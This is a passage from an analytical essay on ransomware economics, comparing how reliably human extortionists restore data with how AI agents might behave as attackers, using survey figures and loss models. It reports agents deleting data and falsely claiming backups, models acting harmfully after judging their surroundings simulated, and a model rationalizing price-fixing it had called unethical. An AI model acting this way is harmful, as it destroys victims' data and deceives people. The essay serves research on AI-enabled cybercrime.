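One laboratory attack offers a little evidence against the idea that agents fixate on their subgoals. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 planned 20 tasks and failed to find an administrator's credentials, but still achieved the final objective. An agent that treated each task as an end in itself might have stayed stuck on the credentials. But this was only one run, and an agent can move on from a failed step without understanding much about its purpose.

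### What a consistent bargainer would change

An agent that does understand extortion could be more dependable than a human attacker. Human attackers get bored with helping victims whose files won't decrypt, or they take the money and disappear. An agent could give every paying victim the same help at little cost.

Under the payment rule from the economics of extortion, restoring data more reliably would be worth a lot to the operator. A victim with data worth $1 million and a 20 percent chance of recovering it without paying should pay at most $600,000 if a human extortionist restores the data for 80 percent of payers. If an agent restores it for 98 percent and victims know this, the limit rises to $780,000, and the share of payers who lose their data falls from one in five to one in 50.

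Consistent pricing would have the opposite effect on victims. In the earlier example, 30 percent of victims value their data at $1 million and the rest at $200,000, and a firm demand of about $333,000 earns the most. A person might relent and accept $67,000 from half of the poorer victims, leaving 35 percent of all victims without their data. An agent that never relented would leave 70 percent without it. The operator might prefer that, since discounts encourage richer victims to hold out, so an agent that understands its operator's purpose perfectly can destroy more data because of that understanding.

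Whether current models would protect a reputation is mostly guesswork. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices in a simulated business, despite having called the practice unethical. Price-fixing is somewhat like a release promise because it usually depends on rivals keeping an agreement that no court will enforce. But agents in the contracting experiment described earlier broke agreements when it suited them.

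Neither test put a model in the extortionist's position. A better test would have the model deal with a series of buyers who can see whether it kept its earlier promises, and would vary how many buyers are left. If the model keeps its promises to protect its reputation, it should do so while many buyers remain, and may start cheating near the end. If it kept its word even to the last buyer, it would be honest by habit. If it cheated from the start, it would be treating each payment as the end of the job.

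### How far the findings apply to criminals' agents

The results from hacking exercises should carry over to criminal attacks better than those from office work. Anthropic thinks the kind of recklessness it found is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a criminal operator would give an agent that instruction. The models in those incidents also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic normally adds, and a criminal would look for a model without such safeguards.

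Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four it reported. But the transcripts came from the company's own tests and training, and many had nothing to do with hacking, so we cannot use them to estimate how often an agent would cause unwanted damage when its job is to attack.

We also rarely know which model a criminal is using. The 2025 extortion campaign ran on Claude, while *Ransomware 3.0* used downloadable models, partly because commercial providers block malicious requests. Downloadable models stay available after better ones appear, so an improvement in the newest Claude may not help a victim whose attacker runs an older model. The agent that wiped its own mail setup in *Agents of Chaos* ran on Kimi K2.5, which is downloadable.

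Criminals' instructions may matter even more, because they often contain lies. The operator in the 2025 campaign claimed to be an authorized security tester. An agent that believed this and cared about the purpose of the test would have reason to keep data recoverable, because a tester's client would not want to lose any. Other lies, such as calling the target a disposable practice server, would have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. An agent that believes its target is disposable has no reason to save the decryption key, even if it understands what people usually want from ransomware.

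## How restrained human extortionists are in practice

Businesses that pay an established ransomware group usually get a working decryptor, even if they don't recover everything. Victims of cruder extortion do much worse, and many pay for data that no longer exists. The human baseline for judging attack agents therefore depends heavily on which extortionists we choose.

### What paying victims get back

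Firms that handle cases for victims report the highest recovery rates. In Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Up 33% As Maze and Sodinokibi Proliferate in Q1 2020* (2020), 99 percent of clients who paid received a working decryption tool, and the tools restored 96 percent of the data on average. These figures imply that paying clients recovered about 95 percent of their data on average (0.99 × 0.96). Recovery varied by type of ransomware, from nearly everything to as little as 40 percent.

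Surveys are more recent and mostly less encouraging. The security company Proofpoint has asked about payment at least twice, and Dark Reading's *Average Ransomware Payments More Than Doubled in Q4 2019* and TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* report the results. Insurance Journal's *Ransomware Study* (2024) covers a poll by the security company Semperis, and TechRadar's *80% of firms that experienced a ransomware attack have paid up* covers one by the insurer Hiscox. Veeam cites its own survey.

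| Survey | What happened to victims who paid | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint, 2019 | 69% got their data back after one payment, and 22% never did | Security software |
| Semperis, 2024 | 35% received no keys or corrupted ones | Security software |
| Hiscox, 2025 | 60% recovered all or part of their data | Insurance |
| Veeam, 2025 | 10% recovered more than 90% of their data, and most recovered less than half | Backup software |
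| Proofpoint, 2026 | 56% regained access after one payment, and 2% never did | Security software |

Between Proofpoint's two surveys, the share of payers who never regained access fell from 22 to 2 percent, while the share who faced further demands rose from 9 to 37 percent. The samples differ, so the exact changes mean little, but the direction makes sense. Coveware found almost no data theft in its ransomware cases in late 2019. In the 2026 survey, attackers had stolen data from almost two-thirds of victims (Proofpoint, 2026), so they had something else to charge for after handing over a decryptor.

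The Sophos survey's published results combine paying the ransom and getting data back in one answer, so we can't use them to work out how often payment works. Of the victims whose data attackers encrypted, 66 percent used backups, 48 percent paid and got data back, and 2 percent recovered nothing. Since 66 and 48 add up to 114, and only 98 percent recovered anything, at least 16 percent must have done both. At least a third of those who paid and got data back therefore also used backups, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a decryptor.

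### Why the figures disagree

Coveware gave two reasons to think its 99 percent figure was too high for victims in general. It advised clients against paying groups with a record of failing to deliver, which kept some likely failures out of the figure. It also worked only with businesses, and individuals seemed to fare worse.

Good advice about when to pay can greatly raise the share of paying victims who get a decryptor, even if attackers become no more reliable. Suppose 100 victims are willing to pay. Seventy face attackers who deliver a decryptor 99 percent of the time, and 30 face attackers who deliver it half the time. If everyone pays, 84 percent get a decryptor. If an adviser talks the 30 out of paying, 99 percent of those who still pay get one.

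Surveys avoid this problem but may reach unusual victims. In the Semperis and Hiscox surveys, about 80 percent of ransomware victims had paid. A study led by Tom Meurs, a cybercrime researcher at the University of Twente, found that only 28 percent of 430 mostly Dutch victims had paid between 2019 and 2022. Meurs used police reports and the records of an incident-response firm. He also found, according to The Record, that companies working with such a firm were the most willing to pay, so the firm's clients are not typical victims either.

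Commercial interest affects both kinds of figure. Ransom negotiators benefit if payment looks dependable, and backup vendors benefit if it looks hopeless. Coveware, a negotiator, has had both interests since the backup vendor Veeam bought it after the 2020 report. Coveware's *Obscura Ransomware* (2025) says that most vendor surveys get the recovery question wrong and that broad averages are useless for urgent decisions. Veeam nevertheless opens a report on extortion with the survey finding that only 10 percent of payers recovered more than 90 percent of their data.

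A well-advised business that pays an established group is still likely to get a working decryptor, probably more than nine times in ten. That estimate rests mainly on Coveware's old figures and Proofpoint's new one, which both show that outright failure is rare. Full recovery is much less certain. Veeam reports that recovery with a key took eight days on average in Coveware's cases, and warns that files in use when the ransomware struck may be damaged beyond repair.

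### How often extortionists come back

Claims about repeat extortion often mix second demands over the same data with new attacks, possibly by someone else. Only a second demand by the same attacker clearly breaks the release promise. Proofpoint reports that 37 percent of payers faced further demands, and Hiscox puts the share at nearly a third. SecurityBrief UK's *Hiscox warns ransomware hits UK SMEs more than once* (2026) reports that among small and medium-sized British businesses that paid, 31 percent faced a further demand and 27 percent faced another attack, not necessarily by the same criminals.

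The higher figures mostly count new attacks. Veeam reports that 69 percent of payers were attacked more than once, and CrowdStrike (2025) reports 83 percent. Semperis found that 74 percent of all organizations attacked in a year, whether or not they paid, were attacked more than once, so these figures don't show that paying attracts further attacks. A survey could show that only by comparing payers with similar victims who refused.

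### Data loss by accident

According to Coveware, when victims pay and still lose files permanently, the usual cause is faulty code rather than an attacker who withholds the key. Its example is Obscura, ransomware that is supposed to add the wrapped key to the end of each encrypted file but fails to do so for files over one gigabyte, so the key is lost. Victims often ask for a free test decryption before paying, but they usually send a small file, so the test succeeds. Coveware sells a service that finds such damage, which gives it a reason to stress the problem, but others can check the code for the fault.

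Human attackers have also permanently erased entire clusters of servers, which no decryption key could restore. Coveware received several reports of this in late 2020. It blamed haste and noted that ransomware criminals are typically careful about deleting data, because they know victims pay to get it back.

### Whether restraint comes from profit, fear or publicity

Profit is enough to explain why extortionists supply working decryptors, since future victims are more likely to pay if earlier ones got their data back. *Ransomware* (2022) mentions that the developers of SamSam, ransomware that people deployed by hand against organizations, offered technical support to make sure paying victims recovered their data.

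Extortionists have often lost little money by giving hospitals free decryptors, even though the gesture looks more like an act of conscience. In May 2021, the Conti group encrypted the systems of Ireland's health service and gave it a free decryptor within a week. The Irish government had already said publicly that it would not pay, so Conti had no buyer for the key. Conti also kept threatening to publish patients' data unless it was paid.

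Fear of the police better explains what happened in Düsseldorf in September 2020. Attackers encrypted servers at the city's university hospital but addressed their ransom note to the university. When the police told them they had endangered patients, they withdrew the demand and supplied a decryption key. Investigators linked the attack to DoppelPaymer, which Coveware had listed earlier that year among the groups still attacking hospitals.

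LockBit's offer of a free decryptor to Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had more to do with publicity. At the end of December 2022, nearly two weeks after the attack, LockBit apologized on its website, offered the decryptor and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible for the attack for breaking its rules. By then the hospital had restored more than half of its priority systems. Even a decryptor that arrives promptly cannot undo the harm of the first days. Veeam cites research that found mortality 35 to 41 percent higher when ransomware hit hospitals.

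Public rules on targets have been similarly flexible. LockBit prohibited affiliates from encrypting hospitals if patients might die as a result, but let them steal those hospitals' data. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, several groups promised not to attack healthcare organizations, but Ryuk and others kept attacking them. Healthcare made up 14 percent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, the second-largest share of any sector.

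After the FBI disrupted the BlackCat group's systems in December 2023, its administrator withdrew the group's rule against attacking hospitals and told affiliates they could now target them. In February 2024, a US government advisory reported that healthcare was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims BlackCat had listed since December. Dropping the rule in response to police action suggests that the group had not been sparing hospitals on principle.

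### Promises that victims cannot check

Extortionists have been least reliable about deleting stolen data. Dissent (2020) reported in *Don't pay ransom on the promise your data will be deleted* that Coveware had seen groups publish data after payment or demand a second ransom for it. LockBit is the clearest case. Veeam says investigators found that the group had not intentionally deleted any victim's data since 2022, a period in which it attacked about 7,000 victims.

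Keeping the data also has some value. RUSI points to Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace launched in March 2026 for data from ransomware attacks. Storage is cheap, and an extortionist who deletes a victim's files gives up whatever money the files might bring in there.

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States, shows how an extortion group can lose its reason to be honest. In February, a BlackCat affiliate encrypted the company's systems and stole patient data. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, later told the US Senate that the company had paid $22 million in Bitcoin, a decision he had made to protect people's health information.

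The affiliate then complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat's administrators had kept the entire payment, and said it still had the stolen data. BlackCat put up a fake police notice and shut down. In April, a group called RansomHub demanded another ransom for the same data.

UnitedHealth had paid the administrators, but it relied on the affiliate to keep their promise, and an affiliate who has received none of the ransom has little reason to do so. Cheating the affiliate put the administrators' reputation at risk, but if the affiliate was owed 80 percent, a common share, it brought them an extra $17.6 million at once. Future ransoms were also worth less to them because the FBI had already infiltrated their operation. In the reputation model, this lowers the discount factor *δ*, so police pressure can make a group less trustworthy shortly before it shuts the group down.

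### Mass attackers with no name to protect

All of these groups had reputations to lose, but many extortionists have none and attack large numbers of victims for small amounts.

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm, which spread from machine to machine without anyone directing it, encrypted more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded $300 or more in Bitcoin. The developers had meant to give each victim a separate payment address, but a programming error made the worm use the same three addresses for everyone. The attackers could therefore match payments to victims only by hand, and security companies warned that paying was unlikely to help. The US and British governments blamed North Korea, which leaves some doubt about how much the attackers cared about ransoms.

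Attacks on exposed databases are a closer match for JADEPUFFER. The attacker's script searches the internet for databases with a weak password or none, logs in, deletes the contents and leaves a note demanding payment for their return. A wave of these attacks hit MongoDB, a popular database program, in January 2017, and others followed. Imperva's *Ransomware Attacks on MySQL and MongoDB* (2017) reproduces a note from the most active group in a wave with 26,000 victims. In it, the group told victims that their data was "downloaded and backed up on our secured servers" and asked for 0.2 bitcoin.

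Ziv (2017), who monitored attacks on MySQL databases that February, saw no evidence that the attackers had copied any data before deleting it. Loeb (2017) reports that rival attackers replaced each other's ransom notes to collect the payment. A victim could therefore pay someone who had arrived after the data was gone.

The most thorough study of this trade is *All your (data)base are belong to us* by van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues (2025). They collected 23,736 different ransom notes from 60,427 compromised servers between May 2021 and April 2024. They traced the notes to 32 groups by comparing the wording, contact details and Bitcoin payments, and found that one group was responsible for 76 percent of the servers.

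To see whether attackers kept copies, the team also set up five decoy MySQL databases for a total of 40 days in 2024. The first attacks arrived after 14 hours on average. In 123 of the 131 attacks, the attackers copied only the first ten rows of each table and deleted the rest, and in the other eight they copied nothing, so none of them could have returned all the data to a victim who paid.

The notes in the 123 attacks matched those of the group behind 76 percent of the compromised servers. If that group behaved the same way throughout, most victims in the study had nothing to buy back. The decoy results don't establish this for earlier years or for every group. One group had run a website that offered victims' databases for sale, so it had probably copied them. But some attackers who copied nothing from the decoys left notes resembling that group's. Either the group had stopped making copies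 or someone had borrowed its wording.

The team also searched for victims' reports and found five people who had paid, all of whom received nothing. This is weaker evidence than the decoys provide, because victims who recover their data are less likely to write to an abuse website. Later descriptions are similar, though, including one from Wiz, a cloud-security company, of attackers who take a small sample and then delete the database.

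### Why these attackers do not keep copies

*Hands Off my Database* (2019), which proposes a way to detect ransom attacks on databases, assumes that attackers keep no copies of the data because copying would slow them down, require storage and increase the risk of exposure.

The revenue figures support that assumption. Van Liebergen and colleagues traced payments worth $498,000, or about $8 for each compromised server. The demands on the decoys ranged from $440 to $900, so $8 per server would mean that roughly 1 to 2 percent of victims paid. (This is rough, because many notes gave no Bitcoin address and the team saw only some of the victims.)

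Suppose that copying and storing a 100-gigabyte database costs $10, which the attacker must spend before knowing whether the victim will pay. If 1.5 percent of victims pay, the attacker spends about $667 on copies for each ransom received, which could be more than the ransom. Encryption avoids this cost because the data stays on the victim's disk and the attacker needs to store only a short key. These attackers therefore have a financial incentive to destroy data without copying it, and a reputation for honesty would have to raise payments a great deal to change that.

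Extortionists can struggle to earn their victims' trust. For *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 Australian victims, most of whom had suffered attacks unrelated to their work. The attackers usually demanded several hundred dollars, and nearly all the victims refused to pay because they did not trust them. One victim was offered a discount and a free test decryption but still did not believe the attackers would restore the rest of the data.

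Even these attackers may have a rule about which targets they attack. In the database study, 47.5 percent of the servers were in China, but none of the 52 servers that one group hit were in that country. If each target were an independent random draw, the chance of this would be about three in a quadrillion. Van Liebergen and colleagues suggest that the group may avoid China. If so, the obvious reason is fear of the local police, since the group had no public image to protect.

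### Which extortionists agents would replace or join

The two kinds of human extortion make very different baselines.

| | Established group attacking organizations | Scripted database attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Typical payment | $769,000 (median in the Sophos survey) | $1,000 or less (94% of payments in the database study) |
| What happens to the data | The attacker encrypts it, and often steals a copy | The attacker deletes it, usually without a full copy |
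| What a payer can expect | A working decryptor, with some files lost | Probably nothing |
| Cost of cheating | Future ransoms | Almost none |

In its first attack, JADEPUFFER deleted databases and claimed without evidence to have a backup, much as scripted attacks do. Language models were probably trained on many published ransom notes that make the same claim, so the agent may have been imitating them.

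But the agent also encrypted some records inside the database. *Hands Off my Database* assumed that attackers would not do this, because it found no standard database commands for it. If the agent had saved the key, which it did not, its operator could have returned those records without paying to store a copy. A competent agent could therefore make database extortion less destructive than it is now.

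Agents seem unlikely to replace the scripts, though, because the scripts already find exposed databases within hours and cost almost nothing to run. RUSI and ZeroFox also expect established groups to adopt agents slowly. ZeroFox expects early adopters to resemble FunkSec, an inexperienced group that used AI to help write its ransomware. FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024 and demanded only about $10,000 on average. Such newcomers would mostly join the existing extortionists rather than replace them.

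The earlier formula for average loss shows how much this matters. Suppose again that each attack affects ten units of data and that 40 percent of victims restore everything from backups. Thirty percent of an established group's victims pay and recover 95 percent of their data, while 2 percent of a scripted attacker's victims pay and recover nothing. Now suppose agents return the data to half of the victims who pay, and victims pay as often as before.

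| Change | Loss per paying victim | Total loss before | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over 100 attacks by established groups | Rises from 0.5 to 5 units | 315 | 450 |
| Agents take over 100 scripted attacks | Falls from 10 to 5 units | 600 | 590 |
| Agents add 100 attacks to 100 by established groups | 0.5 units for the old attacks, 5 for the new | 315 | 765 |

The same agent increases the damage by 43 percent when it replaces an established group and reduces it slightly when it replaces a script. The reduction is small because so few victims of scripted attacks pay. The agent does the most harm when it joins existing attackers instead of replacing them, because all the losses it causes are then additional.

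Scripts mostly reach databases that someone has left open, some of which hold only test data. Until now, the people capable of breaking into better-defended companies have mostly had a reason to keep the decryption key. An agent can get around obstacles that would stop a script, so an operator used to deleting data and falsely claiming to have backups could start doing it to those companies too. The table leaves out this possibility.
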